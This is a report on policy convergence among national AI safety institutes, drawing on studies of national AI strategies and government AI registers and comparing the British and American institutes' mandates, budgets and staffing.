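# Do shared AI policy trends lead national AI safety institutes to similar outcomes?

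## What AI safety institutes are and what it means for policies to converge

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises government on the results. It usually tests frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable in existence at the time. Institutes are best known for pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and more than ten governments now have similar bodies under various names.

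The founding statements of AI safety institutes use similar terms, and most of the institutes trace back to the same few international summits. Political scientists call the growing similarity of policies in different countries policy convergence, and they have argued for decades about how far it goes and what causes it. How much the institutes have converged depends heavily on whether one compares the wording of their founding statements, their organisation charts, their daily work, or what happens in the world afterwards.

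### The founding wave

Britain provided the template for national AI safety institutes. In April 2023, the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most advanced AI models. It had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US government announced its own institute the same month. The governments at the summit signed a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

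Japan followed in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network (the Network), which later began joint testing. But *AI Safety Institutes*, a July 2024 OECD post by Alexandre Variengien and Charles Martinet, listed Australia, France, Germany and Italy as members that had yet to announce a dedicated body.

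*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies traits shared by the British, American and Japanese bodies. Its summary lists three: they were technical government institutions, they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI (as opposed to responsibility for AI in general), and they had no regulatory powers. The main text gives the three traits as safety-focused, governmental and technical, and puts the lack of regulatory powers in a separate list of things the first wave was not. This difference affects which bodies belong to the group. A technical government body with a safety mandate and the power to punish companies would have all the traits in the main text but not all those in the summary.

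Araujo and colleagues also sorted the institutes' work into three core functions. Research covered mostly empirical work on how to test AI systems and make them safer, along with grants and partnerships to build up the field. Standards covered the guidelines and protocols through which an institute influences companies and other governments. Cooperation covered the institutes' role as go-betweens among governments, industry and academics, including Britain's sponsorship of an international scientific report on AI safety. Evaluations were central to all three functions, since a repeatable test is a piece of research, a candidate for a standard, and something two institutes can work on together.

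The three institutes' work by then was much less alike. The British institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and carry out a series of actions on their own, as well as how easily users could get round their safeguards. It had also released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. The American institute had published detailed plans, but no account of completed tests. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development and intended to draw on methods from abroad. Even this was hard to establish from outside. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, lists research and development as the Japanese institute's only role.

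Money and institutional setting varied too. These are the figures that Araujo and colleagues and CFG reported in 2024:

| Body | Home | Funding | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million, with funding secured to 2030 | New, from a 2023 taskforce |
| US AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $10 million for 2024/25 | New |
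| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | New |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Grew out of existing Commission work |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million to set up, in 2022 | Existing centre with a new designation |
| Canadian institute | Not yet public | C$50 million over five years | In preparation |
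| France's AI Evaluation Centre | Two national laboratories | Unclear | Attached to existing institutions |

Araujo and colleagues kept the last four out of the first wave. The EU AI Office regulates AI across the European market, and CFG concluded that it is not an AI safety institute, although it acts as one at international meetings. Singapore had repurposed a body from 2022, and too little was public to tell whether its work had changed. Canada had published almost nothing. France put innovation ahead of safety, which led Araujo and colleagues to wonder whether a second wave with different priorities was coming. China's AI Safety Network had a website in English but not in Chinese, and little visible government involvement.

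### What counts as convergence

Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, worked from an older definition of convergence as the tendency of societies to grow more alike in their structures, processes and performances. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, narrowed this to the growing similarity of policies over time. Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the same journal issue, gave a more specific definition: an increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy, such as its objectives or instruments, across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. Because convergence means an increase in similarity, two governments that have always had the same policy have not converged. Someone who says that AI safety institutes are converging therefore needs to specify which characteristic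 is becoming more similar, among which countries, and since when.

Convergence is usually measured by checking whether the spread of a number across countries (the standard deviation) is smaller at the end of a period than at the start. By this measure, the founding wave was a period of divergence in whether countries had an institute, because all of them began with none. If each of the eleven members of the Network scores 1 for having an institute and 0 for not having one, and a share *p* of them has one, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In October 2023 no member had an institute, so the standard deviation was zero. After Bletchley two did, and it was 0.39. By October 2024, on the generous count of Araujo and colleagues, seven did, and it was 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. It comes down only as the last few governments set up institutes.

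Another measure is whether laggards are catching up with leaders, which is easy to confuse with falling variation. If one institute grows from 10 staff to 20 while another grows from 100 to 150, the smaller one has grown twice as fast in percentage terms, but the gap between them has widened from 90 people to 130. Researchers can also fix a model and measure each country's distance from it. The model stays fixed even if the real institution behind it changes, so other governments could move steadily towards the British institute of November 2023 while Britain moved away from it (both the British institute and its American counterpart later changed their names). Knill also mentions changes in countries' rankings, and warns that convergence on one of these measures does not establish convergence on another.

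Holzinger and Knill add two properties. Scope is the number of countries and policies affected. Direction is whether the average shifts up or down, for instance towards stricter rules. The distinction between direction and variation is important for shared trends, because the average can move while the spread stays the same. If every institute hires ten more people, for example, they all grow but the differences in their size don't change. Holzinger and Knill call this common movement in the same direction and do not count it as convergence.

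Policy diffusion is the process by which a policy spreads from one government to others through learning, imitation, competition or pressure. People often use the term interchangeably with convergence, but Gilardi, in *Transnational diffusion*, stresses the difference between this process and any similarity that results from it. Because governments rewrite what they borrow, a policy can spread without producing much similarity. Governments can also end up with similar policies when none has spread between them.

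### Why policies grow alike

Bennett listed four causes of convergence: emulation, networking among elites, harmonisation, and "penetration", in which outside actors force a state to conform. Holzinger and Knill reworked the list into finer categories.

Pressure, which they call imposition, means that an outside political actor makes a government adopt a policy, often in exchange for money. Their typical case is a loan with policy conditions from an international financial institution. Harmonisation means that governments comply with a legal duty they have accepted under a treaty or EU law. Neither does much to explain the AI safety institutes, because no lender or treaty required governments to create them.

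Competition fits a little better. CFG describes a rivalry in which each government wants to shape international AI governance according to its own vision and sets up an institute to gain a say in it. The standard account of competition, in which governments adjust their rules because companies might otherwise take their business elsewhere, applies only weakly here because an institute without regulatory powers places little burden on companies.

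Policies can also converge through communication between governments alone. A government that learns from others asks whether a programme that works elsewhere would also work at home, and under what conditions. It may then copy the programme, change it, or decide against it. A government that imitates copies a programme without asking this, because many others have already done so, because it does not want to be left behind, or because time is short. Bennett thought that the more urgent a problem seems, the more likely governments are to imitate solutions without much analysis. This fairly describes AI policy in late 2023. Governments can also develop a solution jointly through expert networks, or adopt a model that an international organisation promotes.

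Finally, governments may adopt similar policies because they respond separately to the same problem. Holzinger and Knill give the example of people who put up umbrellas when it rains, without consulting each other. But some people put on a hat or run for shelter instead, so there is convergence if a "similar response" means any reaction to the rain, and much less if it means using an umbrella. Many governments faced the same sudden advance in AI in 2023, and some might have built a testing body without any British example. As Bennett warns, similar policies in several countries do not prove that the countries influenced each other.

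It is not settled which of these causes produced the institutes. Araujo and colleagues say that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three first-wave bodies. This suggests learning or imitation, but they explicitly set aside why the institutes appeared.

The cause of convergence affects how similar policies are likely to become. Holzinger and Knill expect imposition to produce near-complete copies, and separate problem-solving to produce only a loose resemblance unless the countries were already alike. They also note that a broadly defined model is easy to adopt because each government can apply it in its own way. "AI safety institute" is a very broadly defined model, so one would expect it to spread quickly and take different forms in different countries.

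The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They argued that this results from people's separate efforts to deal sensibly with uncertainty and constraint, and they described three processes. Coercive pressure comes from whoever controls the resources an organisation needs. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are uncertain, and it is strongest when few people understand an innovation or its consequences. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share a training and bring the same ideas to each employer. Testing frontier models was a very new skill in 2023, and few people had it, so the mimetic and normative processes both seem plausible for the institutes.

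Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, drew a distinction that matters more for comparing institutes, between an organisation's formal structure (its departments, positions, programmes and stated goals) and its day-to-day work. Organisations adopt some structures because society regards them as proper and modern. Having these structures brings legitimacy and funding, whether or not they help with the work. Close inspection would expose the mismatch, so organisations let their work differ from their formal structure and avoid measuring results too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and gave the example that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." They predicted that organisations in the same industry will resemble each other in formal structure but may vary a great deal in practice.

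*Institutionalized Organizations* predicts that decoupling will be most common where outsiders find the product hard to judge, and gives schools, research units and government bureaucracies as examples. An AI safety institute is a research unit inside a government bureaucracy, and few outsiders can tell a good evaluation of a frontier model from a poor one, so the theory is worth taking seriously here. But the paper is theoretical. It illustrates its propositions without testing them, and it doesn't show that any particular institute is a façade.

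### Five levels of comparison

Much of the disagreement about convergence comes from people looking at different things. Pollitt (2001) made this point about management reform in public services, where different conceptions of convergence easily led to different conclusions about its extent. In AI policy, Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, speak of "divergence within convergence" when governments adopt the same high-level language and then choose different ways of acting on it. Five levels are enough to keep such claims apart:

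- Stated aims: what a government writes about the institute's purpose.
- Formal structure: what the government sets up, including the parent ministry, the internal units and the legal powers.
- Activity: what the staff do with their time.
- Output: what the institute produces, such as evaluations, tools, guidance and advice.
- Outcome: what changes because of the output, such as a flaw fixed, a release delayed or a harm avoided.

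Holzinger and Knill use "output" to mean the policy that a government adopts, which falls under aims and structure in this report. They deliberately studied only output because, they argued, too many other things affect results. They bluntly acknowledged that the "adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation."

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Norland and Westmark, each announce an institute in the same year to test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and advise ministers. Both governments put their institute in the science ministry, with research, standards and international units, and neither gives it any power over companies. The founding documents are so similar that a reader could not tell which country's institute they describe without seeing the names.

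Norland's institute then hires forty engineers and signs an agreement with a large foreign developer to receive each new model three weeks before release. The engineers spend those weeks trying to make the model help with a cyberattack. Westmark's institute has six people, no agreement, and no computers that could run a large model. Its staff read what other institutes publish, translate it and hold workshops. As a result, Norland's institute produces a confidential report to the developer describing a way around the model's safeguards, while Westmark's produces a well-made guide for local companies.

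Outcomes are harder to identify. Suppose the developer reads Norland's report and fixes the flaw before release. The fix is an outcome of the report only if the developer would not have made it anyway, and its own testers might have found the same flaw a week later. The repaired model also goes on sale in Westmark, whose public benefits from a test that its own institute could not have run. But when a start-up in each country builds a model with the same weakness, Norland's institute finds it and Westmark's does not, so only the Norland firm fixes its model. Meanwhile, Westmark's guide changes how local hospitals choose software, and nothing comparable happens in Norland. The two countries match on aims and structure, but their institutes do different work and mostly achieve different results. They share one outcome, the repaired foreign model, because both countries buy from the same company.

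Whether Westmark's institute is decoupled in Meyer and Rowan's sense depends on why it does so little. A ministry that wanted an institute in name but had no interest in testing would fit their theory well. A ministry that tried to hire engineers but could not afford them has a capacity problem, which more money might solve.

### The parts of institutional development

Institutional development is the extent to which a body has the staff, budget, computing power, legal authority, independence and model access it needs for its task. It explains much of the difference between Norland and Westmark, and each part could affect outcomes differently.

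How long an institute's funding lasts matters as well as how much it receives. CFG contrasted Britain's commitment to maintain its institute's funding until 2030 with the American institute's $10 million, which depended on yearly decisions in Congress. An institute that cannot promise a salary beyond next year will struggle to recruit or to start long projects. Staff are scarcer than money. As Variengien and Martinet noted in the OECD post, institutes compete with well-funded AI companies for engineers, and Britain opened a San Francisco office to be near the people it wanted. Without such engineers, an institute can run published tests but is less likely to find a danger that nobody has yet written a test for.

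Computing power limits how many tests an institute can run and how large a model it can test. Britain and Canada agreed to share computing power for safety research.

What a test can reveal depends on the testers' access to the model. With black-box access, they send the model questions and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine its internal workings. It also matters whether they receive the model before or after the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers who see only the finished version can learn how well the refusals hold, but they may miss what the model could do for someone who removed them. Access also includes timing, since a flaw is easier to fix before release than when millions of people are using the model.

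Legal authority affects how much an institute's access depends on developers' goodwill. The EU AI Office can request information from developers and apply sanctions. The first-wave institutes relied on voluntary agreements, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, signed with the US institute in August 2024. In spring 2024, press reports said that some companies had not given the British institute the access it wanted, which the institute denied. Araujo and colleagues thought that in most countries an institute would do better without legal powers, because regulation brings procedure and political conflict, and a small technical body needs to move quickly. They conceded that combining expertise and power in one agency could make the rules technically sounder. Companies may also grant voluntary access partly because refusing risks stricter rules later.

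An institute can lack independence from developers or from government. If it relies on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model, it has a reason to be lenient with the current one, which worried critics of the first wave of institutes. It can also depend too much on ministers, who may lose interest or be voted out. In either case, even excellent tests might produce unwelcome results that never reach anyone who could act on them.

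Legal powers are of little use to an institute if nobody there can interpret what it obtains, and a skilled team without access can test only what is already public. Skilled staff can also help an institute gain access. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, and developers have reasons to flatter a government. If their account is right, though, early spending on staff also gained Britain access, and a government that founded an identical-looking institute without that spending could not expect the same.

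## What national AI strategies and government AI registers show

Stated aims are the easiest of the five levels to compare, because governments publish them. Nearly a hundred countries have a national AI strategy, which sets out what the government wants from AI across the whole country. Far fewer keep a public AI register, which lists the AI systems that government agencies use. Neither kind of document is mainly about AI safety institutes, and most of the strategies are older than any institute. But there are enough of these documents to compare systematically, which is hard to do with a dozen institutes.

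### What 74 national strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin looked for a national AI strategy in 205 countries, including states outside the United Nations. They counted a document only if it dealt strictly with AI and covered the whole country, which excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and defence ministries' AI plans. By the end of 2025, they had found 95 countries with a strategy, 30 more that were writing one, and five whose governments had called for one.

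They then dropped strategies that were not publicly available or not in English. Where a country had updated its strategy, they counted the original and the update as two documents. This left 74 national documents. They added three regional strategies, from the African Union, the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

To code the documents, Faveri and Bhasin first read them all and drew up a list of recurring themes. They sorted the themes into goals (what a government wants to achieve), approaches (how it plans to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect along the way). Broad themes contained more specific ones. Support for national AI research, for example, was a broad approach that included training more graduate students. They then read every document again, copied out each passage that matched a theme, and recorded a 1 if the theme was present and a 0 if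 it was absent. These were some of the totals:

| Theme | Type | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Legislation and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
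| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that any credible strategy is now expected, at a minimum, to support research and commit to ethical use. They also see a gap between the ethical language nearly every government uses and the more specific social commitments that would put it into practice. They warn that this could amount to "ethics washing", in which governments talk about ethics without following through.

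The counts support this warning less firmly than they seem to. The figure of 23 for human rights covers only goals, but the list of themes also includes human rights as a principle, under ethical use. A government that promised to respect human rights while pursuing economic growth would score 0 on the goal and 1 on the principle. The figure for national security may be low because, as Faveri and Bhasin point out, governments may deal with it in a separate document. Canada did this in a 2026 defence strategy that discusses AI throughout.

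### Regional strategies and their members

Faveri and Bhasin also compared each regional strategy with those of the countries in the region. The African Union's strategy matched its members' strategies most closely. Most of its goals reappeared in theirs, and only two of their goals were missing from it. The African Union's strategy is not binding. Faveri and Bhasin suggest, but did not test, that members with little capacity to write their own AI policy used it as a template.

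EU member states largely agreed with the European Commission on economic ambition, skills and regulation. They gave less attention than the Commission to diversity and inclusion, but more often named human rights and national security as goals. In the Nordic-Baltic region, the regional and national strategies were both committed to ethics and democracy, but they shared only five goals and ten approaches in total, and many national goals did not appear in the regional strategy. Faveri and Bhasin read the regional strategy as a declaration of shared values more than a working plan.

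These comparisons depend heavily on the regional text. A regional strategy that covers nearly everything will match almost any national strategy, so the African Union's high score may partly reflect the breadth of its strategy. The EU text dates from 2025, later than nearly all the national strategies in the sample, so most member states cannot have copied it. They may have followed an earlier EU plan from 2018. *Hungary and AI* (Ferenczy, 2025) reports that Hungary did so when it drafted its 2020 strategy.

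### Divergence within convergence

Faveri and Bhasin describe their results as "divergence within convergence", an idea they trace to Howlett and Rayner's 2006 study of forestry and fisheries policy, *Convergence and Divergence in 'New Governance' Arrangements*. Faveri and Bhasin say the countries in that study agreed on broad goals but diverged completely on how to carry them out. Howlett and Rayner themselves were more guarded, reporting only limited convergence even in general aims and ideas, and significant divergence in the tools governments created to implement them.

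Howlett and Rayner's explanation is more useful for AI safety institutes than the label. International and regional bodies prompted the new forestry and fisheries arrangements, but neither international law nor competitive advantage reinforced that push. The pressure to converge was therefore weak, and the policies that countries designed depended largely on the capacities of their public bodies and private companies. The institutes are in roughly the same position, since no treaty requires them and competition between governments only partly explains them. If Howlett and Rayner are right, institutes with similar aims should differ according to what each government and its domestic industry can do.

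But the analogy is imperfect because AI is a growing industry. Howlett and Rayner thought that international attention tended to strengthen private actors at the expense of public ones, while the declining importance of fishing and forestry had the opposite effect. Without a similar decline in AI, companies might gain more power relative to public actors than they did in fishing and forestry, but this is an extrapolation from two very different industries.

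The new study's divergence is between written plans. Faveri and Bhasin's "approaches" are what governments said in their strategies they would do, whereas Howlett and Rayner looked at tools that governments had created. If two strategies differ on public consultation, the governments' stated aims differ, but either government may consult the public a great deal or not at all.

### Problems with counting mentions

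Governments are most divided on a theme when about half of them include it, so a low count does not by itself show divergence. Of 74 strategies, 59 include becoming an AI leader, which Faveri and Bhasin treat as a point of convergence, and 15 include national security, which they treat as a point of divergence. But the split is equally uneven for both themes, with a standard deviation of about 0.40. The low counts do show that few governments wrote these goals into their AI strategies, but that is a finding about what governments emphasise, not how much they differ.

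High counts show that strategies are alike, but not that they have become more alike. Only three of the 74 strategies leave out support for research, so nearly all had it from the start and the figure had very little room to rise. Faveri and Bhasin nevertheless say that convergence accelerated after 2020, and that countries have less and less opportunity to work out their own approach.

The evidence for acceleration is thin because Faveri and Bhasin plotted the total number of mentions in each year. Eighteen of the strategies came out in 2019, five in 2022 and 12 in 2024. A theme that appeared in every strategy would therefore fall from 18 mentions to five and then rise to 12, even if no government had changed its views. Faveri and Bhasin list this among the study's limitations. They decided against percentages because some years had so few strategies. In 2017 there were only three, so a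 single document accounts for a third of the total. That is a fair reason to avoid percentages, but it doesn't make the evidence for acceleration any stronger. A cleaner test would compare each updated strategy with the same country's original, and the dataset already contains such pairs.

The language filter is another limitation that Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge, and it may be larger than they report. They say they excluded 11 strategies because of language, but their appendix labels 20 countries' strategies as non-English, including those of six Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and seven EU member states, about a quarter of the Union. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Governments that publish in English may be writing partly for foreign investors and international organisations, in which case their strategies would share more stock phrases than the excluded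 ones do.

Faveri and Bhasin also caution that researchers have no settled method for measuring convergence, and that using a list of themes drawn from the documents is an imperfect method. Their list has no theme for a state body that tests AI systems, so the counts don't show how many governments had planned to create an institute. The nearest entries are about safe and responsible AI, standards and certification. They suggest adding AI safety frameworks and access to computing power to the list in future work.

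The biggest problem for studying results is that a 1 records only that a theme is present, so a passing sentence scores the same as a billion-euro programme. Hungary, which is on Faveri and Bhasin's list, illustrates how much this scoring can leave out. Ferenczy selected 22 of the more specific and measurable goals in Hungary's strategy, such as a consortium for AI research and a campaign to train 100,000 people, and looked for public evidence of their funding. Total public investment related to AI was an estimated €4.65 billion, but Ferenczy found open financial data for only half of the goals, and three projects accounted for 98% of the documented funding. The government was also supposed to review the strategy every two years, but Ferenczy found no reviews since 2020.

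Ferenczy relied mainly on public documents, plus interviews with two senior people in Hungarian AI policy, so a goal with no published funding figures may still have received money. Hungary is also only one country, but weak follow-up seems to be common. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper about how Brazil could track its own strategy, reports that most national strategies are aspirational and do not specify how the government will carry them out or monitor progress.

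### What registers include and leave blank

AI registers are better evidence of what governments do than national strategies, because they list actual systems, but they are still rare. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three of them had a mandatory register of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

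Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries, from 14 national registers and two international collections. Each source had its own form for describing a system. The researchers matched the headings on these forms to a common set of 23 fields, such as the system's name, the agency responsible, the data it uses and how people can appeal against a decision. They then recorded which fields each form contained.

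All 16 forms had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible, and most had fields for a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. Very few had fields that would help an outsider challenge a system. Only the American form had one for appeals. Two had a field for risks (the Netherlands and the United States), two for the legal basis (France and the Netherlands) and two for external evaluation (France and the United States). As in the strategies, the most widely shared items are those that place the least burden on a government.

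Das and Guha measured how alike two forms were by dividing the number of fields found in both by the number found in at least one, so identical forms would score 1 and forms with no shared fields would score 0. Across all 120 possible pairs, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 and averaged 0.53. They then checked whether sources that started around the same time had more similar forms, as they might if a common design was spreading. Pairs of sources that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and pairs further apart averaged 0.504. When the researchers shuffled the starting years at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time (*p* = 0.184), so the difference could easily be chance. They saw no clear grouping by region either.

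Das and Guha describe this as no significant convergence over time, but their test was narrower. They measured each form once and compared the forms by starting date, which would not reveal whether governments had rewritten their forms to resemble each other after launch. With only 16 sources, the test could also miss a modest effect. The result gives no support to the idea that a shared design spread in waves, and it leaves open whether registers are slowly becoming more alike. Das and Guha call for future work that follows the forms over time.

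They distinguish two kinds of missing information, which is their most useful idea for comparing institutions. In what they call structural omission, the form has no field for something, so no agency can report it. In reporting omission, the field exists but the agency leaves it blank. The American register has 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but the lowest completion rate, with agencies filling in only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's register has five fields and Singapore's eight, and both were complete. Multiplying the number of fields by the completion rate gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, a typical American record has roughly 11 or 12 completed fields, which is still more than Argentina's or Singapore's, but by a much smaller margin than the number of fields alone would suggest.

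The same distinction applies to AI safety institutes. Two institutes may both fail to obtain a developer's model, one because it has no legal right to ask for it and the other because it never uses the right it has. The first institute's government would need to change the law, while the second's would need to find out why the institute's staff are not asking.

Registers with similar forms can also have very different contents. Chile and Colombia had the most similar forms of any pair, at 0.85, but Das and Guha found that the systems they listed were at very different stages of development. The pair scored 0.711 on a scale where 0 means an identical mix of stages and 1 means no overlap, compared with an average of 0.250 for all pairs. About two-thirds of Colombia's entries were systems still in development. The difference between the registers may reflect what the two governments are doing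 with AI, or only what their agencies chose to report.

Even for one country, lists of government AI systems differ depending on who compiled them. Britain's own register had 133 entries and a European collection had 135 for Britain, but Das and Guha could confirm only six systems that appeared in both. For Norway they confirmed 48, out of 179 entries in the national register and 65 in the European one. They accepted a match only when the details clearly agreed, so the real overlap is probably larger. Each list also has its own rules about what to include, so a low overlap doesn't mean that either is wrong. But a researcher who relied on a single list could mistake a difference in record-keeping for a difference between governments.

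### Legal force and what happens in practice

A better coding scheme can fix some of these problems. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in 19 countries and territories and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier model developer. They coded individual provisions instead of whole documents, and recorded whether each one was legally binding, whom it applied to and what it required. When a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a finding.

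Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing AI or checking claims about it, spread across 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Recording only whether a jurisdiction had such provisions would suggest that 80% of them had converged on evaluation. But only six of the provisions were in binding law, and only two placed a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Under most of the 136, the evaluator was assessing its own model or system. The documents usually named a type of test without defining what would count as passing it. Overall, Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions converged on the form of their provisions but diverged on their force.

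Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is biased. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act and then applied them to the EU, which helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. Legal form can also be a poor guide to behaviour. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued AI guidance that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers say their method could not have picked this up without interviews.

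Document studies therefore give good evidence of stated aims and of the parts of formal structure that governments write into law. They give only partial evidence of activity, such as an agency's entries in a register. A register is itself an output, so researchers can judge how complete it is, but the entries do not show whether the listed systems work well or whether publishing the register changed anything for the public.

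The gap is widest for the resources that make up institutional development. Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal powers as its founders set them out, but not its staff, budget or technical skill. Britain's institute started with far more money than Canada's, but the two look the same by this measure because neither can force a company to do anything.

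## Britain and the United States: two institutes founded together

Strategy documents leave out most of what makes an institute strong or weak, so we need to compare actual institutes. Britain and the United States are a good first pair because they announced their institutes in the same month of 2023, for nearly the same purpose, and gave neither one power over companies. Social scientists call this a most-similar comparison, which uses cases that are alike in most respects to isolate the effect of one difference.

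The two institutes are not perfectly matched, because most frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. This gives the US government power over them that Britain lacks. Some of the differences in what the institutes achieve will therefore come from differences between their countries.

### Names, mandates and legal footing

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February and announced a focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. The institute stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the subjects it worked on changed little. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 describes work on cyber, chemistry and biology, areas the institute was already testing in 2024.

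The American institute changed more than the British one. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the revised mission put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. In autumn 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is still part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

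Parts of the US centre's current mandate would also suit the British institute. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Other parts have no British counterpart. The centre also looks for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of "adversaries", guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and works for US dominance of international standards. In March 2026 its chief of staff listed five focus areas, the first of which was to spread AI through the US economy (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026). So the two bodies grew less alike even in their stated aims, where governments usually find it easiest to agree.

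Neither institute has a statute of its own, so a government can reshape either one without asking the legislature. The US government has done so repeatedly. The US institute's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

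The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, described a recent request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

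### Money and staff

DSIT has set aside £240 million for the British institute over the four financial years from 2026–27, or £60 million a year. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports a slightly higher annual budget of about £66 million and also mentions the £240 million. The two amounts almost certainly overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

The US centre's budget is still usually given as $10 million a year, the amount it started with. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for fiscal 2026. ABC News describes the US budget as about an eighth of Britain's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, consistent with the £60 million figure.

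A South Korean member of parliament released comparative data in September 2026 that give a larger American figure. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reported the figures for ZDNet Korea as 121.6 billion won for Britain and 23.2 billion won for the United States. The American sum is about 19% of the British one, more than an eighth (12.5%). Exchange rates can't explain the difference, because both sums are in won. If the British budget is worth $80 million to $90 million, the American figure is between $15 million and $17 million.

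The Korean report gives no breakdown. The $10 million may be what Congress provides for the centre alone, while the larger total includes NIST staff or money from other agencies. This is a guess, but Britain spends at least five times either figure.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | DSIT | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | £60 million to £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million to $17 million on the Korean data |
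| Staff | About 200, with more than 100 in technical roles | 34, with plans for 80 |
| Head in late 2026 | Henry de Zoete | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

The staff numbers, also from the Korean report, suggest that the gap is mostly in headcount. The British institute has six times as many people as the American one. On ABC News's ratio, Britain spends about $400,000 per employee and the United States about $290,000. The British institute also has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion, according to 김.

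American politicians of both parties want the centre to have more funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law. The bill provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. The British institute also pays less than industry but has managed to hire testers.

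### What the two bodies produce

The British institute's main work is testing frontier models before release, including versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Much of what it tells developers is confidential, but it also publishes research and tools. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its testing software, Inspect. In July 2025, it and other funders launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

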